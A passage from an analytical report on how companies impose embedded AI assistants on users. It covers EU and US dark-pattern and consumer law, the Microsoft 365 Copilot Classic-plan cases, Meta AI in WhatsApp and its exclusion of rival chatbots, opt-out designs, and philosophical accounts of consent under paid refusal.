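A Dutch court nevertheless used Article 25 against Meta for resetting users' choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram users could switch from a feed based on their behaviour to one that was not, but the apps switched back when users closed and reopened them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make users' choices last or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court held that undoing people's choices impaired their autonomy and was a prohibited dark pattern. The ruling was interim, and Meta appealed. The court based its reasoning on what the apps did with users' choices, and Bits of Freedom did not have to prove why Meta had designed them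 that way.

### The duty to allow removal and a change of default

The Digital Markets Act comes closest to giving people a legal right to get rid of an assistant. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must let people easily uninstall apps on its operating system, except apps that are essential to the system or device and that other companies could not technically supply separately. It must also let people easily change any defaults on its operating system, browser or virtual assistant that steer them to its own services.

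Where the Commission has listed the relevant service, the article also requires the gatekeeper to ask people at first use to choose their default search engine, browser or virtual assistant from a list of the main providers. The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that this active choice comes too early, before people have tried the alternatives.

The duty to allow removal has led Apple to let people delete more of its own apps, including Safari. The Commission opened an investigation of Apple under this article in 2024 and closed it in April 2025, after Apple had made that change, redesigned its browser choice screen and gathered its default settings into one menu. The Commission did not need to show that anybody had lost money or that Apple had meant to trap users.

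Article 6(3) of the Digital Markets Act has large gaps for embedded assistants. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A panel that only redrafts letters might not qualify, and it isn't clearly an app on an operating system either, since it runs inside another program. The Commission's first list of gatekeeper services, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which imposes few requirements on chatbots unless they use explicitly manipulative practices.

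### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives uneven national interpretations as one reason. The Commission also needs a directly applicable law to enforce the rules itself in some cases, where fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply a year after entering into force. Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the text on 12 November.

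Article 10 of the proposal would extend the DSA's ban, using the same wording, to every trader with an online interface, including Foolscap's maker. The proposal would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the list includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

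European consumer law protects "transactional decisions". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that another clause of the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as one. A design that kept people using Foolscap's free assistant could therefore be unfair even if they never paid for it.

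*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists measures that would make subscriptions easier to cancel: a termination button, renewal reminders and a ban on free trials that turn into paid plans without the customer's active acceptance. Under that ban, the European newspaper in Miller and colleagues' experiment could not have offered its free trials with automatic renewal.

The most contested part concerns features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let people switch these features off, but could leave them on by default. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, defended this by saying that many adults like such features, such as apps that count how many days in a row someone has exercised. The Green parliamentarian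 Kim van Sparrentak predicted that the off switches would become another "stupid cookie banner", and pointed out that the technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, adds that the Commission had considered requiring these features to be off by default. It decided against this partly because it would disrupt business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Because these respondents already favoured regulation, the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants. Virkkunen's claim that many adults like the features also does not establish that they should be on by default.

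### Which designs the rules would catch

Foolscap's subscribers might face a fee, a hidden plan, a missing off switch or a prompt that reappears each time they decline it. Few courts have applied these rules to an embedded assistant, so the entries below are likely readings of the rules that could change with the details of a case.

| Design | American law | EU consumer law in force | Digital Markets Act, for gatekeepers | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
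|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 fee to be without the assistant | Lawful if clear and agreed to | Probably lawful if clear | Breach if charged for uninstalling a covered app | Probably lawful if clear |
| Cheaper plan shown only to people who are cancelling | Possibly deceptive | Probably a misleading omission | Not covered | Probably a misleading omission |
| No off switch | Lawful unless it causes substantial harm | Probably lawful | Breach if the assistant is a removable app | Breach if the assistant encourages compulsive use |
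| Prompt that returns after each refusal | Usually lawful unless misleading | Aggressive in serious cases | Possible breach if it undermines a change of default | Banned if it presses people to reverse a decision |

Hiding a plan is the easiest practice to challenge under general consumer law, because the company has withheld information that would have changed what people did. Australia's consumer regulator has brought a case of this type against Microsoft. Leaving out an off switch is harder to challenge because it conceals nothing. Unless a law specifically requires a switch, a company can usually decide what its product contains, and people who dislike it can in principle buy another.

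The rules almost everywhere are most lenient toward clearly stated fees, so they give companies a reason to replace hidden obstacles with open prices. This can help customers, as the earlier Foolscap figures showed. But most of these laws would not stop a company from charging far more than it loses when a subscriber leaves, as long as it stated the price clearly. European data protection law is stricter about some fees that people must pay to avoid giving up personal data.

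### Whether the rules discourage useful defaults

Technology companies object that such laws will deter them from using designs that help people. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement from the industry association CCIA, warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. The FTC official Christopher Mufarrige, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026), makes the related point that renewing subscriptions by default saves customers effort and prevents service interruptions.

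Companies also argue that existing law is sufficient. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, found this argument in submissions from Apple, Google, TikTok and others, and CCIA Europe (2025) told the Commission that more layers of rules could stifle innovation. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices have spread anyway because regulators must prove unfairness through a complicated assessment each time. Regulators could apply a list of banned designs more quickly than they can complete these assessments.

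The two-step login example is a fair criticism of the drafting. A user who has declined it three times has made a decision, and another reminder is a request to reverse it. Legislators could exempt security warnings without weakening the rest of the ban, because these are easy to tell apart from invitations to turn the assistant back on. The broader claim, that the rules endanger useful defaults, is less convincing. The general rules on unfair or manipulative design restrict what a company may conceal and how it may treat people who say no, but none of them stops it from switching on a feature that most people want.

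The ban should also let a company ask people once, after a trial, whether they want to keep the assistant, as long as it accepts their answer. Subscribers who never chose the assistant have made no decision that the company could be asking them to reverse.

### What a breach or a settlement proves

A finding of unfairness under section 5 bears quite directly on whom a design served. It means the design injured consumers in a way they could not reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers and competition did not outweigh the injury. The company's extra profit does not count as a benefit, so the standard is stricter than equal regard (μ = 1), under which it would count. But the finding concerns results, so a company that honestly misjudged what its customers wanted could also lose the case.

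Breaches of more specific rules can prove much less about a company's priorities. The court's one finding against Amazon's conduct was that it took billing information before disclosing all the terms. This shows that some customers handed over their details without information they were entitled to, but a company could make that mistake through carelessness as well as cynicism. Amazon's internal documents and the nine months of two-click cancellation in Europe are stronger evidence of its priorities, but no court weighed either in a final judgment.

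The DSA Observatory's policy paper *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends banning designs that structurally subject users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. The European Commission's proposal instead retains the tests of deception, manipulation and distorted behaviour. These tests are narrower, but violations are easier to prove because a regulator can test how a page affects people without first deciding how much profit is excessive.

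Amazon settled without admitting the FTC's allegations, and its spokesman told PBS that the company and its executives had "always followed the law". A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing and might end in a larger bill, so the $2.5 billion settlement does not prove that Amazon broke the law. For example, if a company that had knowingly trapped its customers would settle nine times in ten, and one that had made an honest mistake would settle six times in ten, someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of a deliberate trap only to 60%. At trial, the FTC could have won the $1 billion civil penalty only by proving what Amazon knew or should have known, but Amazon's agreement to pay it does not establish that knowledge.

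## Microsoft 365 Copilot, Meta AI in WhatsApp and assistants with a free off switch

Authorities in Australia, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Union have opened cases about Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Meta AI in WhatsApp. None of the cases has reached a final decision, so most claims about the companies' motives are still allegations. But Microsoft does not dispute some of the most important facts, and the filings describe in unusual detail how each assistant reached people who had not asked for it.

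### How Copilot entered Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs, with online storage. In January 2024, Microsoft began selling home users an extra subscription, Copilot Pro, that put Copilot inside these programs. On 31 October 2024, it added Copilot to the standard Personal and Family plans in Australia, one of a few test markets, and raised the price of both. It did the same in most other countries in January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) said that most of its 84 million consumer subscribers would now have Copilot.

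In Australia, the annual price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the price of a Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers paid the new price from their next renewal. Up to six people can share a Family plan, but only its owner could use Copilot.

Microsoft said it had learned from early buyers of Copilot Pro that Copilot was a top reason for subscribing. Those buyers had chosen to pay extra for the assistant, so their reasons are weak evidence of why other people subscribe. Microsoft also said the higher price reflected benefits added over 12 years. This was the first US increase since the plans went on sale, so Microsoft might have raised the price somewhat even without an assistant.

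However, Microsoft also kept a "Classic" version of each plan at the old price, with the same main programs and storage but no Copilot. Since Classic subscribers kept the benefits of the previous 12 years, the extra A$50 in practice bought Copilot, the image editor Designer, and the right to future features.

Subscribers who didn't want Copilot could also turn it off inside the programs, though not at first. Office Watch's *Beware the hidden traps in Classic Microsoft 365 plans* reports that the switch came first to Word, with Excel and PowerPoint due to follow in February 2025. The switch was free, but using it did not lower the subscription price, so subscribers who turned Copilot off still paid for it.

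### The Australian allegations

About 2.7 million Australians had subscriptions that renewed automatically. Microsoft told them about the change through a blog post and two emails. The first email, sent at least 30 days before renewal, announced the AI features and the higher price. The second, sent a week before renewal, said Microsoft would charge the new price unless they cancelled. None of these messages mentioned Classic.

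Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft's messages misled subscribers into thinking they had to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel, when they could have kept what they had at the old price on the Classic plan. To find Classic, subscribers had to open the subscriptions page of their account, press "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

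The Classic plan suited people who wanted to keep Word and their stored files without paying more, and those people had good reason not to press the "Cancel" button that led to it. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, pointed out that many people rely on the Microsoft 365 programs and would not cancel lightly. The ACCC itself depended heavily on consumers' reports to find the plan.

The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the court case, also alleges that Microsoft hid Classic deliberately, to limit how many people chose it and increase the use of an assistant that Microsoft knew many consumers were sceptical of. The document gives no evidence of what Microsoft knew or intended. If the ACCC has internal messages that support the allegation, they would matter as much here as Amazon's did in the dispute over Prime.

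Monthly subscribers paid A$4 or A$5 more each month. If all 2.7 million people had renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$162 million more a year, depending on which plans they had. Its costs would also have risen, because every request to Copilot uses computing power. But a subscriber who never opened Copilot would have paid the whole increase while adding almost nothing to those costs. Microsoft therefore probably gained most from the people least interested in the assistant.

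For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit the company obtained, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, the limit can instead be 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the period of the breach.

### Microsoft's defence

In July 2026, the Australian law firm Maddocks summarised Microsoft's reply in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices*. According to Maddocks, the two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree about what it meant.

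| Point | Position in the Australian case |
|---|---|
| Prices rose as the ACCC describes | Not disputed |
| The blog post and emails left out Classic | Not disputed |
| Subscribers could reasonably expect to hear about Classic | Alleged by the ACCC, disputed by Microsoft |
| Microsoft hid Classic to increase the use of Copilot | Alleged by the ACCC; Microsoft calls Classic a retention offer |
| Microsoft broke the law | Not decided |

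Microsoft argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, and that Copilot is a collection of developing features, not a separate product added to the bundle. That is a fair reason for adding Copilot without asking each subscriber, but it does not explain why the emails left out a plan that some subscribers would have preferred.

Microsoft describes a "retention offer" as a temporary deal for people who have already begun to leave. Many companies make such offers, and advertising them to everyone would defeat the purpose. Classic also would not receive later AI features, and Microsoft intended to discontinue it. A company might reasonably hesitate to steer millions of people towards such a plan.

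But a retention offer usually gives a departing customer better terms than she had before. Classic gave her the plan and price she already had, and only if she began cancelling. If that was good enough to stop people from leaving, some customers who never tried to cancel would presumably have wanted it too. Calling Classic a retention offer may help Microsoft legally, but it is also a substantial admission about motive, because retention offers make money by charging more to customers who don't threaten to leave.

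The defence also relies on the emails' invitations to learn about managing or cancelling a subscription. Those invitations directed people to where they could find a cheaper plan, but didn't mention the plan.

Microsoft's best evidence that it didn't deliberately conceal the Classic plan is that it published instructions for switching to it in January 2025. A blog post that month told existing subscribers that they could switch "for a limited time", and a support article told them to choose "Cancel subscription" and then pick the Classic plan.

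However, the January post appeared 11 weeks after the Australian one, and few people read a software company's blog before renewing. The ACCC cites a subscriber who received a renewal email on 13 April 2025, three months after Microsoft had described Classic in public. The email still gave her the new price without mentioning the old plan. The people responsible for renewal emails may have been using an old template, which would be an innocent mistake but would still reflect poorly on Microsoft.

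Finally, Microsoft says that its Australian subsidiary only resells the subscriptions and should not be liable for messages that its American parent wrote. That argument affects which company might have to pay, but it doesn't explain why anyone left the Classic plan out of the messages.

The law firm Maddocks, working from the written pleadings, expects Microsoft's main arguments to face difficulty because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote, and no ruling or settlement appears to have followed.

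### The apology and the refund

On 6 November 2025, ten days after the date on the ACCC's filing, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers and said it could have been clearer about Classic, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription". It emailed them a description of both plans and offered those who switched to Classic by the end of the year a refund of the price difference since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. A subscriber who had renewed an annual Personal plan once would get back about A$50. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers* reports that customers in New Zealand received a similar statement.

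In its apology, Microsoft admitted that it had communicated unclearly, but not that it had deceived subscribers or intended to. Its email also gave the missing details of the two plans and their prices in a few lines, which weakens any argument that Classic was too complicated to explain in a renewal notice.

The remedy also had a default: subscribers who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan and received no refund. To get the refund, they had to open the email, understand it and switch plans within eight weeks. The research on subscriptions suggests that many people who would have wanted the refund never got around to claiming it.

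Microsoft had a good reason not to move everyone to Classic automatically, since some subscribers were using Copilot. But Copilot uses up a monthly allowance of AI credits that Microsoft gives each subscriber, so Microsoft could probably identify the people who had never used any. It could have refunded them without waiting for them to ask, much as Amazon's settlement provides automatic refunds to people who hardly used Prime.

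Some people had trouble switching. Bruce D (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum, in *I received an e-mail offering 365 Family Classic option but cannot switch*, that the option in his email did not work. CX Today's *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* described a fault in the refund process. A fault is plausible in a hurried campaign and is weak evidence of motive.

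The number of people who switched after the email would be useful evidence. Before it, a subscriber on the Copilot plan might never have heard of Classic, so the fact that she stayed showed almost nothing about what she wanted. Afterwards, at least those who read the email knew about both plans. But some people who liked Copilot would have switched for the A$50 refund, and some who didn't like it would have stayed through inertia, so the number would still be an imperfect measure of what subscribers wanted.

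### The Italian and British investigations

The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, opened an inquiry into the same subscriptions on 26 June 2026. It suspects that Microsoft gave people information in fragments and didn't make it clear enough that the plans now included Copilot and Designer. It also objects that Microsoft apparently moved subscribers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. It is considering whether this was an aggressive practice as well as a misleading one, because it may have unduly restricted people's freedom to choose.

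That second Italian concern goes further than the Australian case because it could in principle extend to the default itself. The ACCC objects to what Microsoft left out of its messages, so a prominent sentence about Classic would have addressed most of its complaint. Calatayud (2026) reports in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* that Microsoft promised to cooperate and said it was committed to complying with Italian consumer law.

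In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) states that the authority has made no finding. The regulator is gathering evidence on whether customers received clear information about the plans and their prices before renewal, and expects to give an update by the end of the year.

In the UK, existing subscribers got Copilot at no extra charge for the rest of their subscription and then moved automatically to the higher price, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, puts the annual Personal plan at £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic.

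This resembles the newspaper's free trial with automatic renewal, except that Microsoft's customers were never offered a trial they could refuse. The free period could still have served them well, because it let them find out whether Copilot was useful before paying for it. The obvious next step was to ask them at renewal whether they wanted to keep it for an extra £25 a year.

Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* reports that Microsoft was reviewing the CMA's concerns and would work with the regulator. The three national inquiries follow from one international rollout, so they should not count as three independent signs of bad intent. Each inquiry still gives an authority a chance to obtain the company's internal records.

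### Meta AI without a way to remove it

WhatsApp users pay nothing for Meta AI, so the dispute about it is mostly over its position in the app. In March 2025, Meta began adding the assistant to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. It put a coloured circle on the main screen that opened a chat with Meta AI. It also added the prompt "Ask Meta AI" to the search bar, so someone looking for an old message might end up using the assistant instead.

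When it opened a competition case in July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) said that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on its users by installing it without being asked. The allegation is tying, in which a company uses a dominant product to push customers towards a second one. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes the allegation as a fairly clear-cut case of abuse, but the regulator has not yet ruled on it.

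The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found in its opening decision that, as of July 2025, users could not remove the circle or the search prompt. They could add a rival such as ChatGPT as a contact, but Meta AI stayed in the same place on the screen.

Users who are content to leave the assistant unopened can ignore its coloured circle with very little effort. Getting rid of it entirely was much harder because it meant leaving WhatsApp, which about 90% of Italians use each month, judging by the regulator's figures. Anyone who moved to another messaging app would lose touch with people or have to persuade them to move too.

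The data terms were harder to follow. Meta said in a notice in the first chat that it did not use people's questions to improve the assistant, but its privacy pages indicated that it did and led to a form for objecting. The regulator could not tell how far Meta used the conversations for training. On its privacy pages, Meta did say that it did not use private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with the assistant.

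The regulator also worries that people will become locked in. Meta AI can remember what people tell it and give more relevant answers later, so the longer they use it, the more they lose by leaving. Memory makes any assistant both more useful and harder to leave. Letting people take their remembered information to another service would keep most of the benefit and make switching easier.

### Shutting out other assistants

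Until January 2026, WhatsApp users who disliked Meta AI could talk to a competing assistant in the same app. Ribera (2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller services Luzia and Poke in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. These assistants reached users through the WhatsApp for Business interface, which companies such as travel agents also use to send and receive messages.

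On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that barred general-purpose AI assistants from this interface, with full effect due on 15 January 2026. In November, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its case to include the new terms. Part of its concern was that consumers are reluctant to change their habits, which would make it hard for shut-out competitors to win them back later (DLA Piper, 2025).

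In December, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots while the case continued, citing a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition (*Meta AI*, 2025). Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to LexisNexis' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*. It argued that the chatbots had strained systems not built to support them.

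The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. On 4 March 2026, Meta let the assistants back into WhatsApp for a fee. Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, describes this as an attempt to appease the Commission and adds that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the free access it had offered before the October change. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) concludes that the fee had, at first sight, the same practical effect as the ban. "At first sight" is a legal standard, which means that the Commission found enough evidence of abuse to justify urgent action but has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp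 to rival AI assistants*, the Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's main arguments that other assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified keeping them out, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. It also reports that the order can last up to three years.

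Meta's first point is partly convincing for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app, but less so for a small service that people mainly know as a WhatsApp contact. The technical argument is plausible too, since a person chatting with an assistant may send far more messages than one asking a travel agent about a flight. But strain on the system would be a reason to limit traffic or charge for it, and Meta first banned one kind of business, which competed with its own assistant.

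The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back* describes a further objection, that Meta should not have to give competitors free access to a paid product. In general that's reasonable, and the assistants had been using Meta's infrastructure without paying for it. But Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told reporters that Meta's fee was too high. The fee fits Meta's explanation if it was close to what the traffic cost, and the Commission's if it was much higher. A published comparison of the fee and the cost would be better evidence of Meta's motive than either side's account.

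Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that Meta said it would appeal this order too. In the meantime, the order protects people who want a different assistant but does nothing for those who want none. That second group has more to gain from the Italian tying case, which was expected to end by 31 December 2026, according to Particle.news' *Italian Antitrust Authority Launches Investigation Into Meta’s WhatsApp AI*.

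The ban still matters to people who only want to know whether Meta AI serves them, because it reduces the competitive pressure on Meta to treat them well. It also suggests that Meta saw value in having the only assistant within reach, beyond any users it could win by offering a better one.

### How other assistants are switched on and off

Gmail users who remove Gemini completely also lose other useful functions. Several other large products make removal simpler.

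Copilot has been an ordinary Windows app since 2024, and people can uninstall it from the settings menu for free. Some other Windows programs, including Notepad, have their own Copilot buttons with separate controls, so uninstalling the app does not remove Copilot from the whole computer.

When Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in October 2024, it asked iPhone and Mac owners to turn it on. In its January 2025 updates, Apple began turning the features on automatically when people set up a compatible device. One free switch turns them all off, and the phone's ordinary functions keep working.

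Amazon includes Alexa+, a more conversational version of its voice assistant, in Prime membership. Early in 2026 it began moving some members' speakers to the new version without asking. Members could return to the old version by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", which is easy for anyone who knows the phrase, but Amazon decides how long the old version remains available.

In February 2026, Mozilla added a single control to its Firefox browser for blocking current and future AI features. The control also stops prompts to try them. It covers page translation too, but people can keep that while blocking the rest.

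| Assistant | How it starts | Way out | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | On, with a dearer plan at renewal | A switch in each program, or the Classic plan for existing subscribers | The switch saves no money; Classic takes searching and may lack new features |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp, July 2025 | On | None for the circle and search prompt | Leaving WhatsApp |
| Gemini in Gmail | On in most countries; off in the EEA, UK, Switzerland and Japan | Free settings | Time, and other useful functions |
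| Copilot in Windows, 2025 | Installed on most new computers | Free uninstall | A little time, plus more for buttons in other programs |
| Apple Intelligence, 2025 | On after set-up | One free switch | Only the AI features |
| Alexa+, early 2026 | On for some Prime members | A free spoken command | The newer functions |
| Firefox, February 2026 | Some features on or offered | One free switch | The AI features, with exceptions the user can choose |

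None of these companies openly charges people extra to go without its assistant. Microsoft comes closest, but its subscribers overpay only if they don't know about the Classic plan or don't get round to choosing it. An open fee could earn as much as an obstacle to opting out, as in the Foolscap example, but the companies may avoid one because charging people to remove the assistant would bring bad publicity.

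The main drawback of opting out in Gmail is losing functions, and giving up functions is the only way to remove Meta AI completely from WhatsApp. Opting out in Windows mainly takes time. Apple's and Mozilla's users have to do little more than find one switch. These two examples show that a large software product can have a simple exit, but not that every product could have the same one. Gemini and mail sorting both need permission to read a person's email, whereas Firefox can translate a page without it.

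### Companies that reversed course

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would regularly save screenshots for an AI system to search later. The company planned to turn Recall on by default on a new range of computers. Security researchers then showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. On 7 June, before those computers went on sale, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, and it later delayed the release to improve security.

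Microsoft switched Recall to an active choice within weeks when public criticism was intense. It took much longer to tell customers about the Classic plan. People were already discussing the plan in online forums, but Microsoft emailed every affected Australian about it only after the ACCC sued, about a year after the price rise. A company that had merely overlooked the problem would have been more likely to correct it when customers first complained. But the people who could have added the missing sentence to the renewal email may not have noticed the omission, whereas Recall's risks were dramatic and drew worldwide attention.

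In December 2025, Mozilla's new chief executive said that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Many users objected, and Mozilla promised a way to turn off all the AI features, which it delivered two months later without a regulator having to intervene. But Firefox users can move to another browser in minutes, and Mozilla probably earns much less from each person who keeps the AI features than Microsoft earns from a Copilot subscriber. A free off switch costs Mozilla less, so it is weaker evidence of concern for users than it would be from a company that lost A$50 a year each time someone used it.

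Mozilla's promise to cover future features is more persuasive. By making it, Mozilla gives up the chance to ask the same people again each time it adds a feature, which is valuable even when each feature earns little.

In its January 2025 updates, Apple switched Apple Intelligence on by default but suspended its AI summaries of news alerts, which had produced false headlines under the BBC's name. Apple was apparently willing to withdraw a feature that embarrassed it and misinformed users, and confident enough in the other features to turn them on without asking users first. An outsider can't learn much from either decision about how Apple would handle a feature that was accurate and profitable but that users didn't want.

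Meta replaced its ban on other assistants with a fee, and then the fee with a month of free access, while the Commission was preparing an order against it. These reversals show that Meta could readmit other assistants despite the strain it had described. They are poor evidence of goodwill, because a company that cared only about its own position would also back down to avoid a worse order.

### Which innocent explanations survive

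Microsoft may have had legitimate reasons for including Copilot in every standard plan. Bundling could have lowered the price for those who wanted it, and Microsoft may have believed that most people would like Copilot once they tried it. The three regulators' cases don't disprove either reason.

Those reasons don't explain the missing plan. Expense can't be the reason, because Microsoft was already maintaining a second version. Worry about confusing people is an unlikely reason, since the explanation in the apology was short. The remaining possibilities are ordinary commercial targeting, deliberate concealment and poor coordination between teams. The first two both involve earning more from subscribers who don't know about the cheaper plan, and differ mainly in whether anyone meant to mislead them.

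Internal records could distinguish these possibilities. If an early draft of the email mentioned Classic and a manager removed the line after seeing a forecast of how many people would switch, that would be strong evidence of intent. If the writers had never heard of that plan, Microsoft would look careless instead. The ACCC's case may make such records public, unless the parties settle first.

The innocent explanation fits the Meta AI circle in WhatsApp better than it fits the ban on rival services. Many apps have buttons that people can't remove, and Meta may see its assistant as one more feature of WhatsApp. Few people would suspect a motive behind a fixed camera button. But unlike the camera, the assistant competes with services that Meta has tried to exclude from the app, and it becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user.

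## When paying to refuse leaves consent valid

Microsoft told its Australian subscribers that it would charge them more unless they cancelled, and it treated silence as agreement. The law often lets a company raise subscription prices this way, but European law is much stricter about the use of personal data. An embedded assistant can raise both issues, because its maker may charge for it and also want to learn from what people type.

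Consent matters because an act that would otherwise wrong someone can be acceptable if they agree to it. Surgery, for example, would be assault if the patient had not consented. Users who have validly consented to an assistant and its data terms have a weaker complaint against the company, even if they later regret agreeing.

### Silence, continued use and payment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be informed, specific and freely given, and to take the form of a clear statement or action. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and the company must be able to prove that they consented. The article also requires authorities to take "utmost account" of whether a company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need.

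Companies can sometimes use data without consent. If a subscriber asked the assistant to rewrite a paragraph, Foolscap's maker could rely on its contract with her to send that paragraph to its servers. It would find it harder to justify training its next model on her letters under that contract. The GDPR does not govern a panel that sits beside the page and collects no data.

Silence is poor evidence of consent because it looks the same whether a person agrees or hasn't noticed. For example, a German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that tracked people for advertising. Entrants could untick it, but in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that leaving it ticked was not consent, since nobody could tell whether an entrant had even read the words beside it. The search engine experiment supports that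 reasoning, since many of the people who stayed on Bing just hadn't got round to leaving.

Continued use is an action, but it often doesn't show consent to how the company uses the data. A Foolscap subscriber who opens the program to write a letter would have done so with or without the assistant. If she then asks the assistant to redraft the letter, she has agreed to let it process the letter, but hardly to let the company keep it for training. Button labels can further obscure what users are agreeing to. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), guidance from the European board of national data protection authorities, warns that wording such as "continue without payment" can mislead people into consenting, because it draws attention to the money they save and away from the data they give up.

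A paid opt-out meets the conditions for consent better than a sticky default does. Someone who reads "$8 if we may train on your documents, $10 if we may not" and chooses the $8 plan knows what she is agreeing to and has actively agreed. She can withdraw later by switching to the $10 plan. If she then stops paying the extra $2, the company can't assume she has consented again, since the EDPB points out that ending a paid subscription is not consent to data use. The remaining question is whether consent is freely given when refusing costs more.

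### Offers, threats and what users were owed

Every price gives people a reason to choose one thing over another, so a fee can't make consent unfree merely by influencing it. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. An offer makes agreeing better than the baseline, while a threat makes refusing worse.

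Nozick used "expected" to cover both what would usually happen and what morally ought to happen, which can differ. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to spare him tomorrow's beating if he does something in return. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people should treat him. Nozick suggested judging such cases by the baseline the man himself would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

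Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relied on the moral baseline and added a second test. A proposal coerces someone only if it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A patient who will die without an operation has little choice about paying the surgeon's usual fee. But if the surgeon doesn't owe her a free operation, the fee doesn't coerce her, and her consent is valid despite her desperation.

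Suppose a Foolscap subscriber pays $96 in March for a year of the program. In June the company adds the assistant and tells her she can keep using the program without it for another $2 a month. She has already paid for the remaining nine months of the plain program, so the company is asking her for $18 to keep what she has. That is a threat on either baseline. The company might reply that its terms allow it to change features, and that subscribers expect software to develop, as Microsoft argues in Australia. That is a good answer to someone who objects to a new button, but a weaker one to someone who must pay to avoid it, because few people expect an update to add a charge for the old version.

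Her year runs out the following March. She has no right to keep Foolscap at $8 a month forever, so the company can offer to renew at $8 with the assistant or $10 without it. The same $2 is now part of an offer, though perhaps an irritating one. A new customer who sees both prices before signing up has even less reason to complain.

The company could call the $2 a discount for accepting the assistant instead of a surcharge for refusing it. The label makes no difference in June or in March, because the baseline depends on what the subscriber was owed.

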